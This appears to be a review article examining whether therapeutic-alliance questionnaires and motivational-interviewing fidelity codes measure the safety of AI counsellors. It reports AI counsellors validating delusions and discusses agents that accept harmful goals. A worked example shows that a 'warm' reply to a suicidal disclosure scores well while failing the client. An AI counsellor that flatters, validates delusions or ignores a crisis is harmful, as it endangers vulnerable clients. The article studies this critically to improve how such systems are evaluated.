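# Therapeutic alliance and motivational-interviewing fidelity as measures of AI counsellors, and whether they capture safety

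## The two measures and what clinical safety means

An AI counsellor is a conversational agent that people use for counselling or psychotherapy. Companies build some agents for that purpose, while others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people talk to about their low mood, drinking or marriage. Users include people who cannot find or afford a therapist, are on a waiting list, or have a therapist and want to talk between appointments. Some agents serve a narrower group. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, for example, uses a standard therapy questionnaire to assess the relationship between parents and an agent made for them.

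Anyone who builds, buys or regulates an AI counsellor needs to know whether it helps or harms its clients. Measuring this directly takes many clients and months of follow-up. Psychotherapy researchers faced the same difficulty with human counsellors and developed measures that need only a session or a short questionnaire. Evaluators of AI counsellors have borrowed two of them. One is the client's rating of the working alliance, the collaborative relationship between client and counsellor. The other is a trained coder's rating of how closely a session follows motivational interviewing, a counselling method. Neither was originally a test of safety, but both have published scoring rules and a long record of use with human counsellors. Both also suit software, which can save a full transcript and present a questionnaire when the conversation ends.

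### The working alliance

The idea of a therapeutic alliance comes from psychoanalysis, where Freud wrote of the patient as a collaborator in treatment. In 1979 the psychologist Edward Bordin restated it to apply to any kind of therapy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe his three components: agreement on the goals of therapy, a shared understanding that its tasks will address the client's problems, and the personal bond between client and counsellor. A client can have some of these without the others. For example, a client who drinks to get to sleep may share the counsellor's goal of sleeping without alcohol, and like and trust the counsellor, but think that keeping a sleep diary is a waste of time.

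Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg turned Bordin's account into a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), in 1989. It has 36 statements, twelve each for goal, task and bond. According to the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital that catalogues clinical instruments, the client rates each statement from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"), for a total between 36 and 252, and the questionnaire takes five to ten minutes. Robert Hatcher and Arthur Gillaspy published a short revised form, the WAI-SR, in 2006. It keeps twelve statements, four for each component.

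How often clients fill in the questionnaire varies. In Li and colleagues' study, clients did so after each 50-minute session. Clinicians who follow *Focus Area*, a help page from the software company Blueprint, repeat it every other month. Clinics also use it for monitoring. The *Working Alliance Inventory* guidance from CCMH, a network of college counselling centres, recommends regular feedback so that clinicians can deal with concerns about the relationship early.

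The questionnaire also has a near-identical form for the counsellor and a version for an observer rating a recording. Li and colleagues compared clients' and counsellors' ratings of the same 728 sessions on a Chinese text-counselling platform. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.30 for goal, 0.30 for task and 0.22 for bond, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. A correlation of 0.30 means that they share about 9% of their variance. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the transcripts and predicted the clients' ratings somewhat better, at 0.43, 0.48 and 0.37. A smaller model, trained on client ratings and expert-edited explanations, achieved correlations more than 70% higher than the counsellors'. All of these clients had human counsellors, so the figures may not carry over to clients of AI. They do show that an alliance score from a counsellor,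 an observer or an LLM judge (a large language model that rates a conversation) is a poor replacement for asking the client. Some researchers have also rewritten the questionnaire for software.

On the WAI-SR, the client rates each statement 1 ("seldom"), 2 ("sometimes"), 3 ("fairly often"), 4 ("very often") or 5 ("always"). One of the task statements, as Li and colleagues translate it, is "I have gained a clearer understanding of what changes I can make." Each component's score is the average of its four ratings.

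Suppose that a client who is trying to drink less gives an AI counsellor 4, 4, 3 and 5 on the goal statements, 3, 4, 2 and 3 on the task statements, and 5, 5, 4 and 5 on the bond statements. Then:

- Goal = (4 + 4 + 3 + 5) / 4 = 4.0
- Task = (3 + 4 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 3.0
- Bond = (5 + 5 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 4.75
- Overall = 47 / 12 = 3.92

The overall figure looks healthy, but it hides the most useful information, which is that the client likes the counsellor but has doubts about the method. For comparison, the human counsellors in Li and colleagues' data averaged 3.89 for goal, 3.65 for task and 4.07 for bond, so clients commonly answer in the upper half of the scale, and a bond score of 4 is about average.

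Some users of the questionnaire report sums instead of averages, which would make this client's total 47 out of a possible 60. *The working alliance in stuttering treatment* used the same twelve statements with seven response points instead of five, for a maximum of 84. A total of 47 is 73% of the way up the five-point version's range but 49% of the way up the seven-point version's. In *The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome Among In‐Patients*, a study of people with anorexia, the researchers warn that scores from the two scales are not directly comparable. The five-point labels also start at "seldom", so a client cannot report that a statement was never true.

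### Motivational interviewing

The alliance questionnaire fits any school of therapy, whereas motivational interviewing (MI) is one specific method. The psychologist William Miller first described MI in 1983, after work with problem drinkers, and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. In *Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rollnick (2023) define it as a style of conversation about change and growth that strengthens a person's own motivation and commitment.

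Motivational interviewing starts from ambivalence. Most people with a habit that harms them have reasons to stop and reasons to carry on, and they voice both, often in one sentence. Statements in favour of change are called change talk. Miller (2023) lists the kinds of change talk in *The evolution of motivational interviewing*. A client may express a desire, ability, reason or need to change, and may go further by expressing a commitment, a willingness to act or a step already taken. The same kinds of statement in favour of not changing are called sustain talk. "I want to stop drinking, but I need it to get to sleep" contains both.

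A counsellor who argues for sobriety tends to prompt the client to argue against it. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026), a review of motivational interviewing for veterinarians, describes the theory behind drawing out change talk instead, which is the client's own case for changing. According to the theory, hearing themselves make that case strengthens the client's commitment, and the behaviour follows. A companion theory credits the empathic relationship itself. The counsellor's main tool is the reflection, a statement that restates what the client has said. With a client who wants to quit drinking, "You'd like to stop" is a simple reflection, since it adds little. "You can picture life without alcohol, and it's the nights that frighten you" is a complex one, because the counsellor has added meaning.

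MI is therefore not neutral. Miller reports that exploring the pros and cons of change equally with ambivalent people tends to reduce their commitment to it. An MI counsellor deliberately favours one side, and somebody has to decide which. Miller and Rollnick saw the danger in this when early trainees seemed to be using the techniques to trick clients into changing. They responded by describing an underlying "spirit", and the 2002 edition of their textbook listed its elements as collaboration, evocation (drawing out the client's motives rather than supplying them) and autonomy. The 2013 edition changed the list to partnership, acceptance, evocation and compassion. They added compassion, a commitment to the client's best interests, because a counsellor can also use some of the techniques for selfish ends.

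### Scoring a session for fidelity

MI fidelity is how closely a session follows the method. The usual instrument is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, from the University of New Mexico's addiction research centre, CASAA. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) lists its intended uses as checking that counsellors in a clinical trial deliver MI, giving counsellors feedback, and helping with decisions on training and hiring.

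Before starting, the coder must know the target behaviour, such as drinking less or checking blood sugar. "Becoming a better person" and "making a decision" are unsuitable targets because coders cannot reliably tell which statements count as change talk about them. Moyers and colleagues also consider the code of limited value when the counsellor does not want to steer the client toward a particular goal. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a bereavement, for example, has no target behaviour, so a low MI score for that conversation would mean very little.

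The coder then takes a random 20-minute segment, usually of an audio recording. Overall ratings are harder to make when a session lasts under ten minutes, and the manual suggests using only the counts described below for sessions of two to five minutes.

The coder gives four global scores based on an overall impression. Each runs from 1 to 5, and the coder starts at 3 and moves up or down.

- *Cultivating change talk*: how actively the counsellor encourages the client's own language in favour of the target change.
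- *Softening sustain talk*: how far the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons against it. A counsellor can score high here when the client voices no sustain talk at all, and Moyers and colleagues accept that this will sometimes produce "dubiously high ratings".
- *Partnership*: how far the counsellor shares power and treats the client as the expert on their own change.
- *Empathy*: how well the counsellor grasps the client's perspective and conveys that understanding. Warmth and support do not count toward it.

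Earlier versions of the MITI had a rating for MI spirit, which the current version lacks. Its four scales still cover partnership and evocation, but compassion has no scale of its own.

The coder also counts the counsellor's behaviours, using ten codes: giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, asking a question, simple reflection, complex reflection, affirming a specific strength or effort, seeking collaboration, emphasising the client's autonomy, and confronting. The coder divides the counsellor's speech into volleys, which are stretches uninterrupted by the client, and gives each code at most once per volley. Several reflections in one volley count as one reflection, which is complex if any of them is. When unsure whether a reflection is simple or complex, the coder chooses simple.

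Raw counts are hard to interpret, so the manual gives formulas for summary scores. For example, in an invented 20-minute session about cutting down on drinking, the coder rates cultivating change talk 4, softening sustain talk 3, partnership 4 and empathy 4. The counts include 16 questions, 14 simple reflections, 10 complex reflections, 3 affirmations, 4 attempts to seek collaboration, 1 statement emphasising autonomy, 2 instances of persuading and no confrontation.

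| Summary score | Calculation | Result | "Fair" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational global | (partnership 4 + empathy 4) / 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical global | (cultivating 4 + softening 3) / 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | 10 / (14 + 10) | 42% | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | (14 + 10) / 16 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| MI-adherent total | 3 + 4 + 1 | 8 | none | none |
| MI-non-adherent total | persuade 2 + confront 0 | 2 | none | none |

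This counsellor scores "good" on the relational side and "fair" on everything else that has a threshold. If the coder had judged just one of the ten complex reflections to be simple, the share of complex reflections would have dropped to 37.5%, below the threshold for "fair".

The thresholds have little support. Moyers and colleagues say that they rest on expert opinion and lack normative or other validity data, although elsewhere in the manual they judge the evidence strong enough to keep the earlier thresholds for complex reflections and for the ratio. Gates and colleagues add that several studies found that clients showed the change talk and behaviour that MI theory predicts even when counsellors fell short of the thresholds. There is no published limit on non-adherent behaviour, so if a counsellor confronted a client repeatedly, probably only the global scores would fall, especially partnership.

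Many chatbots reply to each message with one reflection and then one question. If each reflection can stand alone and does not merely set up the question, the counting rules give such a chatbot a reflection-to-question ratio of exactly 1, which is rated "fair" regardless of how good the reflections are. The chatbot could double its ratio by leaving the question out of every other reply.

The MITI descends from a longer system, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), which *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) dates to 1997. The main difference is that the MISC also codes the client. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* page acknowledges that the MITI is too brief to measure client change talk. MITI coders rate how hard the counsellor tried to encourage such talk and, under the manual,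 do not penalise a counsellor whose client offers none.

In *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, Houck, Moyers and colleagues have coders make three passes through a recording. Coders first rate the whole session on seven scales, six for the counsellor and one for how deeply the client explores personal matters. They then divide all the speech into single thoughts, and finally they code every thought from both speakers. They code each client statement as change talk, sustain talk or neutral, and sort the first two further into commitment, desire, ability, reason, need, taking steps and other. Because the codes stay in sequence, a researcher can check whether a certain kind of reflection tends to be followed by change talk. The counsellor codes are also finer than the MITI's. Advising, directing, raising a concern and warning each have a code, whereas a MITI coder would have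 to fit a warning under persuading or confronting. This coding takes labour, and *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills*, which counts more than 30 variables in the MISC, calls it expensive to use. This explains why most studies settle for the MITI.

### What clinical safety means

Clinical safety means avoiding harm caused by the counselling and responding adequately when a client is in danger from something else. When judging AI counsellors, it is useful to divide safety further into four parts, because each requires different evidence.

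*Response to acute crisis* is what the counsellor does when a client reveals an immediate danger, such as a plan for suicide, an overdose, a violent partner, or the shaking and confusion of severe alcohol withdrawal. An adequate response involves recognising the danger, asking about it plainly, and getting the client to emergency or human help. A clinician can judge this from a transcript, but only if the transcript contains a crisis. Most do not, and even a thousand conversations without a crisis reveal almost nothing about how an agent would handle one.

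An *adverse event* is a harmful occurrence during or after counselling, such as self-harm, a relapse or a hospital admission, whatever its cause. Researchers record the event first and judge its connection with the counselling afterwards, because people with depression or addiction also suffer such events without counselling. Studies need follow-up outside the conversation to find these events, a comparison group to interpret them, and many clients to estimate how often they occur. If none of 100 clients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

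*Gradual worsening* is an increase in symptoms or a decline in daily functioning over weeks or months. It overlaps with adverse events, because a trial may log worsening symptoms as an event if somebody notices them, but often nobody does. For example, a client with compulsive worries might get reassurance from a chatbot every evening. Each conversation brings relief and none contains anything alarming, but after two months the worries are worse. Only repeated measurement of symptoms would reveal this.

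*Dependence* is reliance on the counsellor that displaces other people, other treatment or the client's own ways of coping, or that continues without helping the client. Heavy use alone does not establish dependence. A person who does a ten-minute breathing exercise with an app every night may be following the treatment. Assessing dependence requires evidence of how the reliance affects the rest of the client's life and how the client responds when the service is unavailable. Clients can also become dependent on a human therapist, but they usually see the therapist for about an hour a week, whereas a chatbot is always available.

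An agent can do well on one part of clinical safety and badly on another. For example, an agent that gives a crisis line number whenever a user mentions despair might pass a simple crisis test while its regular users grow more isolated.

### Reliability and criterion validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result for the same thing, regardless of who does the scoring or which of its items they use. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts what it is supposed to stand for, such as benefit or harm.

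For questionnaires, researchers often report internal consistency, one aspect of reliability, as Cronbach's alpha. It gets closer to 1 as the answers within a scale move together, and 0.7 is a common minimum. In *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the patients' WAI-SR answers gave 0.80 for task, 0.76 for bond and a questionable 0.66 for goal. For the MITI, the main concern is whether two coders agree. According to *Primary care nurses’ performance in motivational interviewing*, coders of an earlier version generally needed more than 40 hours of initial training to reach good agreement. Even so, in *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, which also used an older version, the researchers discarded all five global ratings because coders agreed too little on them, and kept only the counts. An LLM judge scores instantly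 and without training, but someone still has to compare its scores with those of trained human coders before relying on them.

A reliable measure may still lack criterion validity, and a measure that is valid for one criterion may not be valid for another. For example, a client's alliance score might predict how much less they drink after three months, but not whether the counsellor would recognise alcohol withdrawal. Two measures and four parts of safety make eight such relationships, and each needs its own evidence.

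## What the items and codes can register when a client is in danger

Before collecting any data, an evaluator can learn something about a measure's criterion validity by reading its items and coding rules and checking which scores would change if a counsellor did something dangerous. Good test cases are missing a client's suicidal intent, agreeing to a goal that would harm the client, and endorsing a delusion. A measure with no content about danger could still track safety indirectly, for instance if attentive counsellors are both better liked and quicker to notice a crisis, but the case for using it to measure safety would then rest entirely on data.

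### The twelve alliance statements

WorldVistA's *WAI-SR (53) MH TEST/SURVEY SPEC (601.712)*, a file for health-record software, gives the full wording of the WAI-SR. None of the twelve statements mentions danger, symptoms or harm, so a safety failure can lower the score only by changing how the client feels about the counsellor or the work.

The four goal statements, as Blueprint groups them, concern collaborating on goals, working towards agreed goals, agreeing on what is important to work on, and understanding which changes would be good for the client. Suppose a client with anorexia wants to lose another five kilograms and an AI counsellor draws up a plan for it. To the client, all four statements are true, and a counsellor who refused could lose points on every one. Moyers and colleagues touch on this problem in the MITI manual, noting that eating less and exercising more might suit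 someone who has just learned that their body mass index is over 25, but not a client with anorexia. Whether a goal is good depends on facts about the client, and two people can agree on a goal while both ignore those facts. The goal statements are more likely to register missed suicidal intent, because a client who hints at suicide and is asked about beer in return may well doubt that the two of them agree on what is important.

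The task statements are about whether the work makes sense to the client. One is that therapy "gives me new ways of looking at my problem". If a client believes that the neighbours are listening through the wall, and the counsellor suggests that they might also be using the heating pipes, the client would probably endorse both that statement and "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct." A counsellor who gently questioned the belief would risk a lower rating on both. Suicidal despair could also lower these ratings, since a client without hope may not expect therapy to change anything, but that would happen whether the counsellor had responded well or badly.

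For the bond statements, the client rates whether the therapist likes them, whether the two respect each other, whether the therapist appreciates them, and whether the therapist cares about them even when they do things the therapist disapproves of. A safety failure such as ignoring a disclosure could lower all four ratings, but only if the client notices it. A client who gets a warm reply may feel understood and give a 5. The statement about disapproval is the only one of the twelve that presupposes a counsellor who sometimes objects. If an agent never objects to anything, the client has to guess at the answer.

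Asking the counsellor instead would not solve this problem. The therapist's version in NIDDK's *IBSOS Working.Alliance.Inventory.Therapist WAI.T Form*, which researchers used with irritable bowel patients, has parallel statements about respect and agreement, and a counsellor who had missed the danger could rate them highly in good faith. Clients who have died, gone into hospital or abandoned the service also do not fill in questionnaires, so average scores tend to leave out the worst failures.

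### One disclosure and two replies

The MITI has many more rules than the questionnaire, and an example is the easiest way to see how they apply. Suppose a client and an AI counsellor have been discussing how the client could cut down on drinking, and the client writes: "I haven't had a drink all week. But I've got a box of tablets next to me, and after tonight nobody will have to worry about me again."

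The safe reply below follows the plan that *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) uses to judge AI counsellors in a crisis. The counsellor should assess the danger, de-escalate (which includes getting the client away from the means of harm), recommend emergency services, and bring in a human where the service has one. The warm reply does none of this. 988 and 911 are the American crisis and emergency lines.

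| Reply | Utterance | MITI code | MISC code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "Are you thinking about killing yourself right now?" | Question | Closed question |
| Safe | "Please put the tablets in another room." | Persuade | Direct |
| Safe | "Then call 988 or 911." | Persuade, already counted | Direct, already counted |
| Safe | "I'm bringing a crisis counsellor into this conversation now." | None | Structure |
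| Warm | "You've gone a whole week without a drink, and that took determination." | Affirm | Affirm |
| Warm | "You're tired of being a worry to people, and you want that to be over." | Complex reflection | Complex reflection |
| Warm | "You know yourself best, and where we go from here is up to you." | Emphasise autonomy | Emphasise control |
| Warm | "How can I help you tonight?" | Seek collaboration | Open question |

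Under the MITI rules set out by Moyers and colleagues, every kind of question gets the same code and "only one question per volley is coded", so also asking about a plan in the same message would not change the coding. The instruction about the tablets is advice, which counts as persuading when the counsellor gives it "without an explicit statement or strong contextual cue emphasizing the client's autonomy". This applies even to advice meant to protect the client. One of the manual's examples of persuading is a recommendation always to wear a bicycle helmet. The sentence about the crisis counsellor describes what will happen next in the session, and coders leave such statements uncoded.

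A counsellor could avoid the persuading code by changing the wording. "The 988 line is open day and night" would count as giving information, which covers facts and opinions offered "without persuading, advising, or warning" and is the code coders prefer when in doubt. "May I suggest someone to call?" would count as seeking collaboration, the code for a counsellor who "explicitly attempts to share power or acknowledge the expertise of the client". The suggestion that followed would be coded as persuading with permission, which is not counted in the non-adherent total. Adding "but the choice is yours" would earn one more adherent code. Steenstra and colleagues word the step about means as a question about whether the client can move away from them, which would also avoid the persuading code. Their next step, a plain instruction to call, would not. Most of these changes improve the score by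 making it easier for a client in danger to say no.

The table shows how each reply changes the summary scores when added to the invented 20-minute session from the previous section. The last two columns show the scores if the crisis takes up ten volleys. In the safe version, each volley contains a question and an instruction. In the warm version, the counsellor follows the first reply with nine more volleys, each containing only one complex reflection.

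| Summary score | Before | One safe reply | One warm reply | Ten safe volleys | Ten warm volleys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 42% | 42% | 44% | 42% | 59% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 0.92 | 2.13 |
| MI-adherent total | 8 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| MI-non-adherent total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

After a single reply, the two sessions score almost the same, and both are in the "fair" band on the two scores with thresholds. After ten volleys, the less safe session scores higher. The counsellor who kept reflecting reaches "good" on both scores, while the one who kept trying to get help falls below "fair" on the ratio. A skilled crisis worker would probably have a somewhat better ratio than the safe counsellor in this example, because they would also reflect and affirm while giving instructions, but their persuading count would still rise. *Benchmarking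 Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-adherent total of zero for all ten models on a set of 96 written transcripts. That result is therefore good news only where no client needed an urgent instruction.

The global scores depend on the coder's judgement, but the manual's descriptions also tend to favour the warm reply over one that checks for risk. Coders give low scores for cultivating change talk when the counsellor puts assessment ahead of the client's talk about change, and checking for suicide risk is assessment. The manual gives laying out a plan of action as an example of poor partnership, and preferring to discuss a client's strengths "rather than probing for deficits" as an example of the best. The warm reply also fits the description of high empathy, since it captures something the client meant and did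 not quite say. A coder with clinical training would presumably be horrified by the reply and might alert somebody, but the coding form has spaces only for the target change, the four global scores, the ten counts, and where the segment starts and ends.

The coder may never see the client's disclosure, because it may fall outside the segment being coded. In a 50-minute session, a random 20-minute segment has about a two-in-three chance of including a disclosure made at the halfway point, and about a 7% chance of including one made two minutes before the end.

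### How the longer code changes the result

The 2008 version of the MISC would separate the two replies more sharply. Miller and colleagues' list of MI-inconsistent behaviours includes directing (giving an order), warning (predicting a bad outcome unless the client acts), confronting, and advising or raising a concern without permission. The safe reply contains one inconsistent behaviour (directing, counted once per volley) and no consistent ones, so it is 0% MI-consistent. The warm reply has four consistent behaviours and is 100% MI-consistent. If the safe counsellor added "You could die if you take those" and "I'm worried about you being alone tonight", the inconsistent count would rise from one to three, because the first is a warning and the second raises a concern without permission, which counts even when the concern is specific.

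With the finer codes, a researcher could pull out every direction and warning and read what the client had said just before, whereas the MITI's persuading count mixes "call 911" with advice about diet. The client codes would not help find the crisis, though, because they concern only the target behaviour. "I haven't had a drink all week" is coded as a step towards change. The sentence about the tablets is coded as neutral because it has no bearing on drinking. Under Miller and colleagues' rules, a change-talk code overrides a neutral one in the same turn, so the coder would record the client's message as a step towards change.

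### When motivational interviewing should give way

The manual by Moyers and colleagues gives no instruction for a session in which a client discloses suicidal intent. The closest it comes is an example in which a client who keeps failing to control their blood sugar wonders aloud about having a "death wish". The sample replies are a simple reflection about feeling discouraged and a complex one about sabotaging oneself. The example is meant to teach the difference between these two kinds of reflection, and the client's remark is probably a figure of speech. But a counsellor can only find out whether the client means it by asking, and neither sample reply includes that question.

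The manual contains some protection against misuse. Moyers and colleagues accept that a session with a low score for cultivating change talk "may still be highly empathic and clinically appropriate". They also allow more than one target, provided each is something the client does. An evaluator could add a second target, such as moving away from the tablets and accepting help. The client's reasons for living would then count as change talk, and the warm counsellor would score badly for not drawing them out. But coders must know the target before they start, so somebody would first have to read the transcript for danger. The instructions in the safe reply would also still count as persuading.

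MI's founders describe it as a method with a limited purpose. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), an American government guide, quotes their definition of MI as a style for "the common problem of ambivalence about change". An excerpt from their textbook, published by Guilford Press, places guiding between directing and following, and says a common example of directing is a doctor explaining how to take a medicine. Rollnick (2010) tells clinicians learning MI to practise guiding rather than directing. Rollnick, Miller and Butler (2023), in *Motivational Interviewing in Health Care*, treat detecting symptoms and deciding which intervention will help most as further skills that clinicians have to learn. These descriptions imply that a competent clinician also does things that are not MI, though they set no rule for emergencies.

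Allina Health (2020), an American hospital group, is more explicit in its training slides. It advises against MI skills when a patient has the immediate means and intent to hurt themselves or someone else, because the helper should not then support collaboration and autonomy. The client with the tablets meets that description. Allina Health does recommend MI for suicidal thoughts short of that point, reasoning that a suicidal person is often in an internal struggle. An MI trainer interviewed on the podcast Talking to Change has spent years in emergency mental health work, which includes engaging people in immediate crisis and leading them to a suitable service. So the disagreement is mostly about the point at which a helper should stop using MI. Allina Health leaves that partly to the helper's education and confidence, but the developer of an AI counsellor has to decide it in advance.

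Human counsellors trained in MI do change style when they fear for someone's safety, though not always wisely. A Guilford Press chapter by Melinda Hohman describes a study of British child-protection social workers who listened less, challenged parents and took over as the expert when they felt the danger to a child was too great. Hohman presents this as a lapse, but in some of those homes it may have been the right response. A fidelity score would have fallen either way, so a low score in a dangerous case does not show whether the counsellor panicked or acted properly.

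### Four arguments against reading a good score as safety

These examples suggest four general arguments, which differ in how much they prove.

An alliance score depends on the judgement of a client whose illness may impair it. Depression might convince a client that nobody could like them, and mania might make any plan look brilliant, so the score could be too low or too high. This problem affects some items more than others. A very ill client can still be the best authority on whether they feel respected. But whether the method is "correct", and which changes would be good for the client, are partly questions of fact. Illness can distort the client's answers to these, though only data could show how much.

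The objection that client and counsellor may agree on the wrong goal is harder to answer, because Bordin defined the alliance by agreement, regardless of the merit of what they agree on. This seldom causes trouble with human counsellors. Most would refuse to help a client with anorexia lose weight, so a high goal score usually means that the client agrees with someone who has independently considered whether the goal is safe. An AI counsellor that accepts whatever the client proposes would get the same score even though nobody had considered the goal's safety. Evidence that the questionnaire works with human therapists may therefore not apply to AI counsellors, even though the wording is identical.

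Validation can also raise bond and empathy scores whatever the counsellor validates. In principle, both coding manuals guard against this. Moyers and colleagues keep support out of the empathy score, and Miller and colleagues distinguish accepting a client from agreeing with the client's opinions. A counsellor can reflect a client's delusion that the neighbours are listening ("You're sure that they're listening, and it's frightening") without endorsing it. But Miller and colleagues also count support, which includes agreeing or siding with the client, as MI-consistent, so telling this client "You've got a point there" would improve the session's score. Saying "I don't think they are listening" is disagreement, which both systems count as confronting. The MITI has a partial exception. When a client says "I'm a terrible mother" and the counsellor contradicts her, the coder can record an affirmation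 because the disagreement is in her favour. A generous coder might extend this to contradicting a suicidal client who says that nobody would miss them, but it is difficult to see how it would cover a delusion. Steenstra and colleagues observed AI counsellors validating delusions in simulated sessions.

The last argument is that a session average hides one grave error, and the coded exchange supports this for the MITI counts. Coders generally don't give a global score of 5 to a segment with prominent poor practice, but four scores of 4 are enough for "good". Alliance ratings also average over time, so a client whom the counsellor failed badly in one session out of twenty can truthfully choose "very often". Averaging across clients dilutes the failure further. If one client among 1,000 drops from 5 to 1 on every item, the mean falls by 0.004.

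### What defenders of the measures can reply

A strong alliance can plausibly help protect clients, because people are more likely to confide in someone they trust, and a counsellor cannot respond to a danger that the client keeps secret. Clients may also stay in treatment longer, and Steenstra and colleagues count dropping out as an adverse outcome. But a client in danger gets an adequate response only if they disclose the danger and the counsellor then handles it well, so the probabilities of these two steps multiply. With invented figures, a well-liked agent that is told of 60% of crises and handles 20% of those well would help 12% of clients in danger, while a less popular one that is told of 30% and handles 90% of those well would help 27%. Staying in treatment likewise helps only if the treatment is good. Low alliance scores are more useful for safety, since Steenstra and colleagues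 count poor alliance among the ways in which harm builds up unnoticed. A low score is therefore a reason to review a session, but a high score does not make review unnecessary.

Alliance and fidelity instruments were not built to measure safety, so the fault lies with whoever infers safety from their scores. Steenstra and colleagues avoid this inference by classing alliance and fidelity as quality of care and measuring crises, warning signs and adverse outcomes separately. But as the coded exchange shows, the MITI and the MISC count some of the right actions in a crisis as faults, so handling a crisis well can lower a fidelity score. A developer who trained or selected an AI counsellor for high fidelity, without separately testing how it handles crises, could end up with one that is slower to say "call 911".

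### Whether a program can be party to an alliance

Some critics deny that a program can agree, respect or care, as items about "my therapist" assume it can. Steenstra and colleagues describe the criticism that language models imitate therapeutic conversation without the human basis it needs, and that users come to overestimate the agent's capacity for care. In the Gresham College lecture *AI as Therapist?* (2026), Matt Jones draws a related distinction between responsiveness and empathy, and asks where automated comfort displaces responsibility. If the critics are right, a client who gives 5 for "I believe my therapist likes me" is mistaken, and a high average bond score means that the mistake is common.

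The other side can answer that clients never had direct access to a therapist's feelings. A human therapist may dislike a client and hide it well, and researchers would still accept the client's rating as a measure of the alliance as the client experiences it. The philosophical objection is most serious for the four of the twelve statements that concern the bond, because they attribute attitudes to the counsellor. The four about goals require agreement, but this could mean only that the program keeps to the goal the client has chosen. The four about tasks mostly concern the client's own view of the work, and would make sense applied to a self-help book.

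In *Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance*, Henson, Wisniewski and colleagues (2019) searched for research on alliance in smartphone treatment of serious mental illness. They found five studies, none of which had tried to quantify the relationship with the app itself. They thought that replacing "therapist" with "online therapist" in the existing questionnaire was not enough, because what matters face to face may not matter equally online. They proposed a short digital version that still covered goals, tasks and bond, but did not say what the relationship consists of when the software works alone.

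The dispute may not matter much for predicting benefit. If clients who feel a bond with a program improve more, the rating is useful whether or not the program feels anything. Safety is different, because people infer what someone will do from whether they seem to care. A human therapist who cares about a client will often telephone after a missed appointment, consult a colleague or call an ambulance. A client who believes that a chatbot cares may expect the same from a service where no person reads the messages. One of Henson and colleagues' five studies followed men who had come to hospital after harming themselves and who used an app alongside therapy. When an interviewer asked one man whether he had felt supported by the app between sessions, he said it had given him no security because it didn't work. Evaluators could ask every client of an AI counsellor what they think would happen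 if they told it they were in danger, then compare the answers with what the service actually does.

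## What alliance and fidelity predict in human therapy

Reading the items shows what a score could register, but finding out whether scores track clients' outcomes takes data. Psychotherapy researchers had collected decades of such data before anyone gave these measures to chatbot users, and nearly all of it concerns benefit to clients.

### Alliance and improvement

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) is the largest synthesis. It pooled 295 independent samples, about 30,000 clients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. Alliance ratings had a correlation of 0.278 with client outcomes, or about 8% of the variance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a client whose alliance rating is above the median has a 59% chance of doing better than the median client, compared with 41% for a client whose rating is below it.

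The correlation between alliance and outcome depends on who the clients are and when they answer. It was 0.14 in substance use treatment, or 2% of the variance, and 0.15 for eating disorders. It was 0.22 for ratings from the first five sessions and 0.30 for ratings from near the end. By then a client has a good idea of whether therapy has worked, so hindsight probably accounts for some of the later figure. The Helping Alliance Questionnaire even has a subscale on satisfaction with the outcome, according to *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, a German survey that used it. The correlation was still 0.24 in the 150 samples that used a version of the WAI, which has no such subscale.

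The synthesis contains little about harm, and none of its ten outcome categories is adverse events. The closest are dropout, at 0.18, and risk behaviour, at 0.17, which researchers used almost entirely with people in substance use treatment. A few of the newer studies that Flückiger and colleagues list measured outcomes closer to serious harm, and their results differ widely. In a Swiss trial with 57 people who had attempted suicide, the correlation was 0.56 for an outcome combining depression and suicidality. It was 0.08 among 101 people with borderline personality disorder, for an outcome that included suicidality, and 0.07 for dropout and violence among 423 offenders. It was 0.02 for hospital readmission among 212 Dutch patients, whose therapists rated the alliance.

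Researchers also disagree about whether a good alliance causes clients to improve. Clients who are already improving, or who were easier to help from the start, might simply give higher ratings. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, describe this as a debate over whether the alliance is an epiphenomenon, or by-product. Researchers can't ethically settle it by assigning some clients to a deliberately poor alliance, so they use statistical adjustment instead. In 66 of the studies in the 2018 synthesis, researchers reported the correlation between alliance and outcome both before and after adjusting for factors such as early improvement and initial symptom severity. It fell from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the by-product view, though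 only for the factors that the researchers measured.

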